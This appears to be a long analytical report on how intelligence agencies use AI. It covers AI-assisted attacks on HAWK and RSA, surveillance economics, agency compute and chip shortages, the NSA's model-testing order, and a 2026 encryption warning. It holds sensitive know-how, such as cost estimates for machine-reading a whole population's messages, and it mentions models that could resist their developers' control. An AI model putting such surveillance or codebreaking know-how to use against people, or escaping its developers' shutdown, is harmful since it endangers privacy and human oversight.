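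American services say little about their own hacking. SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026) reports that in mid-2026 the CIA made offensive cyber operations a core mission of its Center for Cyber Intelligence. The Decoder reports that the centre plans to use more AI. These reports are evidence of intent, but no American operation has become public in nearly as much detail as the Chinese one.

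### Breaking codes

Companies have published AI-assisted attacks on ciphers, but no intelligence service has. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message or software update. Anyone who works out the secret signing key can forge signatures and could, for example, pass off spyware as an official update. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for an American standard.

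Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. It worked with one Anthropic researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice, but did not know whether anyone could find one until Mythos did. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

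Larger HAWK keys are still impractical to break, and the attack affected no system in use. The designers could have restored the old level of security by doubling the key size, but small keys were part of HAWK's appeal.

RSA, by contrast, is used worldwide. An RSA key contains a very large number made by multiplying two primes, and anyone who can find those primes can read messages meant for the key's owner. On 19 September 2026 Stephen Weis, who works at Anthropic, factored an 896-bit challenge number with Claude's help and published the two primes on his website (Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*). This broke a record set sixteen days earlier. The record before that had stood since February 2020, according to Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, an entry in an online catalogue of primes.

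Claude's contribution was to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the computation then took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is equivalent to roughly 1,100 chips running continuously.

The standard formula for the best published factoring method gives a rough estimate of the work needed to break larger keys. A 1024-bit key would take about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, or some 900 GPU-years. That would cost about $16 million at $2 per chip-hour, plus the cost of the memory. A 2048-bit key, the usual minimum today, would take around a trillion GPU-years.

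The older keys are also getting easier to attack. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents found two ways to reduce the cost of an attack. *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* (Ferreira, 2026) describes another attack as within a state's reach but not yet very practical. This attack applies to RSA without the random padding that most systems add. *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that 2048-bit keys remain secure against all of these methods, and that the newest findings, from 30 November, are theoretical and leave RSA intact.

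Outsiders can only guess how far ahead of public research the services are. The services employ many mathematicians and have no reason to announce a success. GCHQ, for example, kept its discovery of public-key cryptography secret for decades. Services may also hold recordings of encrypted traffic from the 2000s, when 1024-bit keys were common, and a few of those might now be worth spending $16 million to read.

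Having people check results slows public research more than it would slow an intelligence service. Mythos took a week to find a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was right. They couldn't test it by running it, because the full attack would take far too much computation. A service mostly wants attacks that it can run, and it can check those by trying them on real messages.

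AI models vary in how well they do codebreaking. In July 2026, researchers from Anthropic and several universities released a test of 191 codebreaking tasks. Five models broke between 65% and 86% of the easier ciphers, but only six to twelve of the full-strength ones, according to The Hacker News (2026).

A service may be able to read encrypted messages without new mathematics. Mythos also found programming mistakes in several widely used encryption libraries, and such mistakes can expose messages even when the cipher is sound.

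### Recruiting and running human sources

Recruiting a spy means persuading someone, usually over months of meetings, to commit a serious crime. Mulligan, who recruited spies in Latin America, describes how AI could help. His article is about what the CIA should do and contains little about what the agency does now.

Before meeting a source, an officer could give a secure model the source's social media posts and the reports of earlier meetings. The model would suggest topics to avoid, objections to expect and what to wear. Mulligan cites studies in which AI matched humans at persuasion in narrow settings. Those results may not carry over to recruitment, because a recruited official risks prison or death, while people in such experiments risk very little by changing their minds.

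AI could also help to vet sources. Small drones could check that an agent works where he claims to. One model distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy by analysing their faces, but only in a laboratory, and Mulligan expects it to do worse in the field. He also suggests that embassies let an AI system handle the first contact with strangers who offer secrets. Most of these strangers are frauds, disturbed people or plants from a rival service, but the CIA has found some of its best sources among them.

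Dishonest sources can use the same technology. An agent who has lost access to secrets can give a model his old reports and ask for plausible new ones. Convincing fake documents and photographs once required the help of an intelligence service, but a fraud can now make them at home. On balance, AI may make sources harder to trust.

Mulligan wants all CIA case officers to learn enough about AI to recognise useful information, including about export control evasion and incidents where developers lose control of a model. He thinks some people who work on AI will care little about beating China, but might help a country they believe will develop the technology safely.

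### Surveillance at home

AI is making it harder for officers who meet sources abroad to avoid the local security service. Following one trained officer around a city used to take several teams with cars. Now cameras record everyone, and software can search the recordings for an officer's face and for anyone who visited the same spot a week later. A senior CIA technology official quoted by CSIS said in 2018 that some local services no longer needed to follow the agency's officers to know where they were. CSIS also says that China's Ministry of State Security has developed an AI system to track American spies and other foreign agents.

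The software still struggles to tell a spy's signal from normal behaviour. An officer can leave a memory card inside a discarded paper cup, and a security service cannot investigate every piece of litter in a city. As Mulligan points out, though, the service can check every cup a suspected spy drops, so a long list of suspects is useful.

The same tools work on a country's own citizens, where the fall in cost matters most. East Germany's Stasi had about 90,000 staff and even more informants to watch 16 million people, yet it could follow only some of them closely. If 50 million people each said or wrote 5,000 words a day by phone and message, they would produce 500 times the traffic in the earlier example. Reading it all would take 2.8 million people, but about 1,700 H100s could do the same work and would cost around $50 million at 2025 prices.

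Such a state would first have to get hold of the messages. Encryption between users' phones prevents it from reading them in transit, so it would have to break into the phones or force companies to help. It could buy other data. According to CSIS, American intelligence advisers have found that commercial data covers nearly everyone and is as sensitive as data that once required targeted collection. The calculation also doesn't account for accuracy. A false alarm that wastes an analyst's morning in foreign intelligence could lead to a citizen losing his job or his freedom when the surveillance is domestic. People who know that a machine is reading their messages may also censor themselves, however accurate it is.

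Evidence on domestic use is the weakest. The arithmetic shows that mass reading is affordable, but not which governments do it, and the services involved have strong reasons to keep it secret.

### Which uses need a frontier model

The uses differ in how much they depend on having the best model:

| Use | Model needed | Chips needed to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting intercepts | Ordinary | A few per million messages |
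| Imagery | Small and specialised | Depends on the area covered |
| Hacking with known tools | Good at programming | Few |
| Finding new software flaws | Frontier | More as the search widens |
| Finding new attacks on ciphers | Frontier | Moderate |
| Factoring RSA keys | None, once the software exists | Thousands |
| Preparing to meet a source | Ordinary | Very few |
| Reading a whole country's messages | Ordinary | Thousands |

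Price is another reason for services to use ordinary models for bulk work. The AES attack took a billion tokens of output and cost roughly $100,000, or about $100 per million tokens. At that rate, reading the day's million intercepts with Mythos would cost about $75,000, while an ordinary model could read them in 84 chip-hours on rented H100s for under $200. An agency could use the ordinary model to discard 99% of the messages and pay about $750 for Mythos to read the rest.

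A limit on training would therefore affect some of the services' work more than the rest. It would delay models that are better than Mythos at finding flaws in software and ciphers, but the services would keep the models they already have. They could also train new models for sorting. A model with 16 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data takes just under 10²⁴ operations to train, so it would escape the ban that Scher and colleagues propose, although the service would need approval and have to accept monitoring.

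A regime to restrict bulk reading would have to control how states use their chips after training has finished. The 1,700 chips needed to read a whole country's messages would be hard to find, and the four needed by the agency with a million intercepts a day would be even harder.

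## How much computing power do intelligence services have?

Training a frontier model in secret would take far more chips than sorting intercepts or reading a whole country's messages. No intelligence service publishes how many chips it has. People often assume the number is large because they believe intelligence services are years ahead of everyone else in technology.

### Are the services years ahead?

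Intelligence services were once ahead of public researchers in cryptography. Around 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ realised that two people could exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key, but he could not find a practical way to do it. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. It was essentially the RSA system that three MIT researchers published in 1977. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman published two years later. GCHQ kept all this secret until December 1997.

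GCHQ was therefore about six years ahead on the idea, four on RSA and two on the key exchange, but it gained little from its lead. The method needed more computing power than most 1970s equipment could provide, so the agency put it aside. University researchers and companies turned the same mathematics into the encryption that protects online shopping.

The NSA had a longer lead on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. IBM designed DES with advice from the NSA. The cipher scrambles a message partly by replacing groups of bits with others, using small tables called S-boxes. Neither IBM nor the NSA would explain the choice of tables, so critics suspected a deliberate weakness.

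In 1990 two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks for patterns in how the results differ, which give clues to the key. DES resisted the attack surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of its designers at IBM, explained that IBM had known of the attack twenty years earlier, had chosen DES's tables to resist it, and had kept quiet at the NSA's request.

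So the NSA was about sixteen years ahead of the universities, but IBM had found the attack by itself. The NSA may also have had gaps in its knowledge. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi published a different attack on DES, and the tables gave much less protection against it.

The NSA's budget was another advantage. The agency had pressed for a short key, and DES ended up with a 56-bit one. Diffie and Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could break it, a price hardly anyone else could have paid. With a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, the machine would try all 7 × 10¹⁶ keys in about 20 hours. By 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, could build a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in less than three days.

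A few gifted mathematicians can still put an intelligence service ahead in codebreaking, but training a large language model takes many chips and engineers, and companies now spend far more on both than the services do. Gilbert Herrera, who became the NSA's head of research in 2021, was responsible for helping to prevent "technology surprise". Six months after ChatGPT appeared, he said AI was developing "much faster than I ever expected", according to The Record's *The NSA’s research chief on emerging tech*. He later told MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, that large language models are expensive to make but very cheap to use.

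A secret programme to rival OpenAI's would have needed tens of thousands of modern chips, and the American agencies were short of them three years later. This is evidence against such a programme, although a research chief might feign surprise to protect one.

Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's chief technology officer, suggested that the agency might build its own model because commercial models did not suit intelligence work. The Lexington Institute's *Intelligence Community Search For A Large Language Model Poses Unique Challenges* predicted that such a project would probably fail, because the government could easily pay for the computing but might not find the data or the people. Security clearances make hiring harder, since many of the best AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens.

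### The chip shortage of 2026

In May 2026 the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced AI chips for the intelligence agencies, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Congress still had to agree to the request. Meanwhile, the administration was moving $800 million from other purposes to get some computing power sooner.

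The agencies particularly lacked Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, which combines an ordinary processor with two AI chips. The newest versions of ChatGPT required it, so the CIA and the NSA had trouble testing or using those versions on classified networks. Anthropic's Mythos runs more efficiently on Grace Blackwell but also works on the previous generation of chips.

Four older chips could sort a million intercepts a day using an ordinary model, but larger models and agents can need more computing power. The largest models are too big for one chip and run across many linked ones, and a model working as an agent may write thousands of words for every word a person reads.

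The agencies run most of their classified AI on Amazon's cloud. Amazon has hosted American secrets since the CIA gave it a $600 million contract in 2013, using data centres that are physically separate from its commercial ones. Adding new chips to these data centres is difficult. Nvidia's main Grace Blackwell system is a rack of 72 AI chips that draws about 120 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a typical older rack, and needs liquid cooling. Many older data centres have neither the power supply nor the cooling pipes for it.

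Amazon cannot quickly convert a modern commercial data centre to classified work either, because the necessary isolation is difficult to add to a building full of other customers' machines. Even with the money, the agencies would have had to wait for new construction.

Intelligence services could instead use models over the ordinary internet, but former officials warned that this might expose secrets. For example, an analyst who asks about a particular centrifuge part reveals to the company running the model what the agency is looking for.

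The reports of a shortage come from unnamed officials, who may have wanted Congress to approve the request. A White House spokesman complained about leaks and "unverified claims" but did not discuss the shortage. It is believable because the Pentagon, in its own budget documents, described its AI computing as "scattered clusters" of chips that it wanted to replace.

### What Congress did with the request

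Congress has not disclosed whether it approved the $9 billion. Its intelligence committees authorise spending, and its appropriations committees provide the money. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approved its bill for 2027 by 14 votes to 3 but put the sums in a classified annex, which has the force of law. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) gives only the total the administration requested for the National Intelligence Program, $81.9 billion.

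The House committee wants to "significantly" increase funding for frontier models, again without a public figure, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). In the same bill, the committee complains that the agencies omit a significant amount of their funding from the budget documents they send to Congress. Even politicians with access to secrets may therefore struggle to track the spending.

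In June the administration asked for an extra $67.1 billion for the Pentagon, mostly to pay for the war with Iran. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* (2026) lists $12.1 billion of this under "Other Classified Programs", with no breakdown. That amount is large enough to include the $9 billion, but the public figures do not show whether it does.

Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, told senators in July that the request included "advanced computing". The Department of War's *FY26 Supplemental Written Statement* (2026) includes the computing in an $11.6 billion item that also covers drones, satellites and cyber defences. That total almost equals the sum of three lines in the June request: $2.4 billion for drones, $4 billion for satellite programmes and $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". If the computing is in the third line, it costs less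 than $5.1 billion and cannot be the whole $9 billion.

Democrats criticised the request as funding for a war that Congress had never authorised, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump’s budget supplemental would secure billions for munitions, emerging defense tech* (2026). If the request included money for the chips, that money depended on the outcome of a dispute about Iran.

### What $9 billion would buy

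Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, provide the figures needed to estimate how much computing power the money buys. They wrote for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. By their figures, a dollar of hardware bought 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second at 16-bit precision in 2025, which implies about $45,000 per H100. They also set aside a fifth of the budget for other costs, which raises the total to about $56,000 per H100. At that price, $9 billion buys about 160,000 H100-equivalents.

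The number of operations such a fleet can perform is:

Operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so Berg and Ho assume 40%. An H100's peak speed is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds:

160,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations

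That is nearly three times the compute used to train Grok 3, which Berg and Ho considered the most compute-intensive model in mid-2025. The same fleet could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations, the size Scher and colleagues want to ban, in just over two hours.

The price is the weakest part of this calculation. Berg and Ho expect a dollar to buy 30% more computing power each year, which would raise the total to about 210,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. But chips were scarce that year, and secure buildings cost more than ordinary ones. The agencies might get between 100,000 and 250,000 H100-equivalents. They would receive fewer actual chips, because each Blackwell chip has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s.

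Leading AI companies have much more computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2025 that his company would have well over a million AI chips running by the end of that year. OpenAI has not published an exact figure for today, but companies have kept buying chips, so the agencies' $9 billion might now match less than a tenth of a leading company's fleet.

Berg and Ho also estimated that the United States could have 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 if it pooled the private sector's chips in a national project and spent about $244 billion a year on it, the same share of its economy as it spent on the Apollo programme. That would be enough for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations. The $9 billion would buy 0.6% of that computing power.

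| Fleet | H100-equivalents | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Bought with the reprogrammed $800 million | 14,000 | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| Bought with the requested $9 billion | 160,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
| OpenAI's expected fleet, end of 2025 | Over 1 million | Over 7 × 10²⁷ |
| National project, end of 2027 | 27 million | 1.9 × 10²⁹ |

Berg and Ho think the national project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average demand. This looks too low because they assume that chips working at 40% of peak speed use only 40% of their full power. A chip waiting for data still draws much of its full load. At full power, the same chips would need 18.5 gigawatts. Berg and Ho found that 8.8 gigawatts of newly planned gas-fired capacity was due in the United States in 2027, enough for the lower figure but not the higher one.

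They also warn that a war over Taiwan might prompt a national project and could also stop the supply of chips just when the government wanted more. Engineers would need time for trial runs before attempting a run so much larger than any before it.

### What the services own, rent and could take over

The services own relatively little modern AI hardware, as far as the public record shows. The NSA's best-known data centre, in Utah, opened in the 2010s with a power supply of about 65 megawatts. If the agency removed everything else, the building could run perhaps 46,000 H100s. The $9 billion order would fill about 890 Grace Blackwell racks, which would draw around 107 megawatts before cooling, so the Utah centre could not run them all.

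The best-documented classified machine is El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California. It has about 44,000 AMD chips, each roughly comparable to an H100 for AI work. It is mainly used to simulate nuclear weapons, but the US government could instead use it to train a model in secret.

The Pentagon wants to own much more computing power. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan for government-owned data centres, built from the start to hold the most sensitive secrets. At the same price as before, that would buy about 520,000 H100-equivalents. The NSA might get a share, since it is part of the Defense Department. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* describes another request, which may overlap with the first.

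Both plans rely on a special budget bill outside the normal annual process, and the smaller one relies on it entirely. In late September, Senate Republicans were preparing to leave Washington without approving the $350 billion that Trump wanted for defence, according to Political Wire's *Senate GOP Leaves Trump’s Defense Boost in Limbo* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee has moved nearly $69 billion of requests that relied on such a bill into the regular budget, including money for fighters and missile defence, according to its *Defense, 2027*.

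An agency could secretly own a fleet of AI chips, but its budget limits the fleet's size. If the agencies had secretly spent a tenth of an $82 billion programme on AI chips every year for three years, they would have about 440,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than half of what OpenAI expected to have in 2025, and the agencies would have had to cut spending on satellites, salaries and everything else by a tenth.

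Rented capacity is growing faster. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for the US government, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its classified and unclassified government regions. That is enough power for more than 900,000 H100s, though intelligence agencies would share the capacity with the rest of the government. Amazon did not plan to start building until 2026.

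An agency can also rent the model along with the chips. Defense One (2026) notes that the NSA's "access" to a model could mean several things, such as using it through a service the company controls or running a copy inside a government environment. Only the first arrangement lets the company withdraw the model remotely.

The government could take over far more computing power than it owns or rents. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can make companies put government orders first. Trump used it in June 2026 to speed up weapons production, and officials invoked it more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic. No court has decided how far the act would let him commandeer an AI company's data centres. But he might not need to commandeer them, because a company that depends on government contracts and export licences has good reasons to cooperate.

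An intelligence service could not use a commercial data centre to read top-secret intercepts until somebody had secured the building. But developers can train a frontier model mostly on public text, so a state could begin a secret training run in an ordinary company's data centre without bringing in any classified material. Berg and Ho estimate that combining American companies' resources would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, even without any new chips.

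### Dependence on suppliers

In 2026 the NSA learned how easily it could lose access to a model it did not control. The Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic allow "any lawful use" of its technology, but Anthropic wanted to keep some limits, including one on surveillance of Americans. In February the Pentagon moved to cut the company off and make its contractors do the same, and it labelled Anthropic a threat to its supply chain.

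Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA had kept using Mythos anyway. The agency is part of the Pentagon, which was telling a court at the time that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had authorised the NSA's use of Mythos as a way around the chip shortage.

By May Anthropic and the government were finalising a classified contract for the NSA, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The contract left out the words "any lawful use" and barred the agency from using the model on Americans' data. Intelligence officials could accept these terms more easily than the Pentagon, since the law already restricts their spying on Americans. The shortage of computing power probably helped Anthropic too, because the NSA could not easily run OpenAI's newest rival model.

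On 5 June President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, or NSPM-11, which the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) sets out in full. Besides holding agency heads accountable for lawful use, it tries to make the agencies less dependent on any single company:

- Agencies must be able to take on the most advanced models quickly, and from several vendors. They should normally adapt commercial or open-source models, but may build their own where security or the mission requires it.
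- Through contracts or other means, they must ensure that no company or adversary can disable a model they depend on, or change it significantly without the government's approval.
- They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, as far as the law allows. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year.
- Officials had 90 days to draw up a plan to give all the national security agencies enough computing power, including new high-security AI data centres. The plan depends on Congress providing the money.

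The rule against outside control is hard to reconcile with the Paris Call, in which Anthropic and OpenAI promised to keep a way to shut down their own models. If a model on a classified network began to behave dangerously, its developer would have to ask the government to turn it off.

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two new models, Mythos 5 and its general-purpose version Fable 5, away from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not be sure of complying while the models stayed available, so it shut them off for all customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5.

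The department later let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to GovCon Wire. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* reports that more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, were due to regain access. The NSA was probably one of them, but in August a senior NSA official would not say which models the agency was using.

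The new rule on suppliers would not have prevented this, because it covers only companies and adversaries. A copy of Mythos 5 on the NSA's own chips could have kept running, unless the government had ordered the NSA to stop too. An agency that wants secure access to AI therefore has a strong reason to hold both the chips and the weights. That arrangement would be the hardest for an international inspector to monitor.

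### Britain and China

Britain's services seem to depend on American suppliers even more than the NSA does. In 2021 the Financial Times reported that GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 had agreed to store secret material in Amazon's cloud, on servers in Britain. The government has published nothing about how many AI chips the services use. Britain's best-documented AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, serves civilian researchers and has 5,448 Nvidia chips, about 3% of the number the $9 billion would buy. Britain is also exposed to decisions made in Washington. The June order on Mythos 5 covered all foreign nationals, with no exception for allies.

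Much less is known about China. Its industry ministry put the country's total AI computing power at 788 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in mid-2025, equivalent to roughly 800,000 H100s running at 16-bit speed. That total covers companies as well as the state, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the chips were idle or whether the total included chips that reached China in breach of American export controls. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips alone provide about a million H100s' worth of computing power, more than the ministry's total.

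There is no reliable public figure for the computing power of China's Ministry of State Security or People's Liberation Army. Reuters found in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies and state laboratories had bought restricted Nvidia chips, but only in small batches and through public tenders, which would not show secret purchases.

The difference between owning computing power and commandeering it also matters less in China. State-owned telephone companies run many of the country's largest data centres, and a 2017 law requires every organisation to support national intelligence work, so the intelligence services could probably get computing power from a company without buying any.

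China's security services would have about 8,000 H100-equivalents if they controlled 1% of the ministry's total, and about 80,000 if they controlled 10%. Both percentages are guesses. Either fleet could finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations within two days, but a run the size of Grok 3's would take the smaller fleet about two years and the larger one about ten weeks.

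## What happens when an intelligence agency tests a country's AI models?

The NSA was short of modern chips in 2026, but that year it gained an official say over models it did not own or run. The government already had some access to models before their release. The Biden administration made voluntary testing arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 the Trump administration reached broader agreements with large technology companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. Government reviews could affect how and when a model came out, but officials were not blocking releases.

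US officials disagreed about who should test AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small civilian office in the Commerce Department, does this work. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported that the spy agencies wanted the work too, and that the White House seemed to prefer them. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted both involved. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reported him saying it would be "insane" for the agencies to lack early access to models that could be used for hacking.

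### The order of 2 June

President Trump settled most of the argument in the NSA's favour with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave the Treasury Secretary, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA sixty days, until 1 August, to set up a testing programme. They had to consult the Commerce Department but did not need its agreement. The programme works like this:

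1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well a model can attack computers, and choose a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models count as a "covered frontier model". He must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others.
3. A developer can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. A developer can also ask, while still building a model, whether it will be covered.
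4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
5. Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when the trusted partners get the model. The public might wait much longer. The order calls for "appropriate" limits on use and disclosure but does not define them, so what the government may do with a model during that time depends on terms that each developer negotiates.

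Developers can refuse to hand over a model, but they have no say in how the NSA classifies it. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, complained about this in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026): "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might not learn why its model crossed the threshold, or even that it did.

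The ban on licensing covers only Section 3. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used other powers to keep Mythos 5 away from foreign nationals, and Anthropic had to shut the model off for everyone. A company that has seen this may not regard a request from the NSA as entirely voluntary.

The programme also has a limited scope. The benchmark measures hacking, so a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or resist its developer's control, without becoming a covered model. The White House has excluded open-weight models from the voluntary testing, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Anyone can download the weights of these models, so a developer cannot withdraw one if a dangerous ability turns up later.

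### From one programme to a wider role

By August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, was saying that the agency wanted access to "all the models". *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that he would not name the companies taking part. In its *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Budd's office asks about reports that CAISI, which does civilian testing, was directed to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If those reports are right, the public lost its main official source of test results in the same month that the NSA began building a
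secret source of its own.

On 29 September several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI), a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors a month before they know the standards.

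Private auditors could make the system less dependent on the NSA. But an auditor without a security clearance could not see the classified benchmark, and auditors would be judging the companies that pay them.

Trump has also put the work under an intelligence official, choosing Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead his Super Intelligence Task Force. Clayton oversees the country's intelligence agencies, including the NSA. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) writes that the agency's hidden work on AI safety "almost certainly" influenced the choice.

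VandeHei goes much further in his Axios article of 6 December. He claims that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. He names no sources or models, so outsiders cannot tell whether he is counting Mythos 5, whose withdrawal was public. If he means other models, the United States already has something close to the licensing system that its own order says it did not create.

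### The encryption episode

The best-documented case of the NSA intervening in AI research concerns encryption. Secure internet connections usually rely on RSA or elliptic curves, two kinds of public-key cryptography. Both depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly on an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could solve them, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards, has been publishing "post-quantum" replacements since 2024. Few organisations have switched. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) quotes a security executive who said that 95% of the certificates his company saw among its customers still used 2048-bit RSA and none were post-quantum.

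AI companies had published codebreaking results earlier in 2026, but none affected encryption in wide use. In private, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who were testing unreleased models separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies told the government, and they have confirmed this publicly. VandeHei adds, without naming a source, that the conversations began in the summer and that Google was involved to a lesser extent. In his account, the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute.

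"Enough compute" could refer to vastly different amounts. The best published attack on a common 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Suppose a new method cut that to 2¹⁰⁰. Cryptographers would call the curve broken, because the attack would be 268 million times faster than the designers promised. But a million chips, each doing a billion steps a second, would still need about 40 million years to recover one key. At 2⁸⁰ steps the same chips would need 38 years, and at 2⁷⁵ a little over one year. The companies have not said how many steps their discoveries would require.

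Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then reportedly paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) attributes this to two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. One said that Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, and both said that Google's work had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei also reports that the administration made a request, but says it is unclear whether every company complied. He says intelligence officials fear that China could steal the research and use it to break encryption.

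On 30 November Anthropic published a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers soon found that it needed far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Many people nevertheless confused this paper with the secret findings when the NSA issued its warning two days later.

In its warning of 2 December, the agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It told the owners of national security systems, the networks that carry classified and military information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Sabin (2026) noted in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the agency did not name the companies or the weak algorithms. VandeHei says the agency published the warning sooner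 than even the companies had expected.

The government's tone varied. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) sets the warning beside a joint statement from the same day, in which the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". An order Trump signed in June had given agencies until 2035 to finish changing their encryption, and until 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems, so "immediately" was a sharp change of pace. Eight large companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, supported the faster move. A cryptographer told Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

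Nobody had named an algorithm, so people guessed. The price of bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell sharply. NIST (2026) issued its own statement late on 3 December but named no algorithms either. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected what others had said. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, had heard from a source that P-256, one of the most widely used elliptic curves, was broken in the cryptographers' sense. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a major encryption library, suspected the same family of curves after studying which algorithms the NSA had told operators to remove.

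OpenAI and Anthropic responded on 5 December with a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed", that the post-quantum standards did not share them, and that the public faced no immediate threat. Both companies said they would move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were making it harder for anyone to use their models to attack widely used cryptography.

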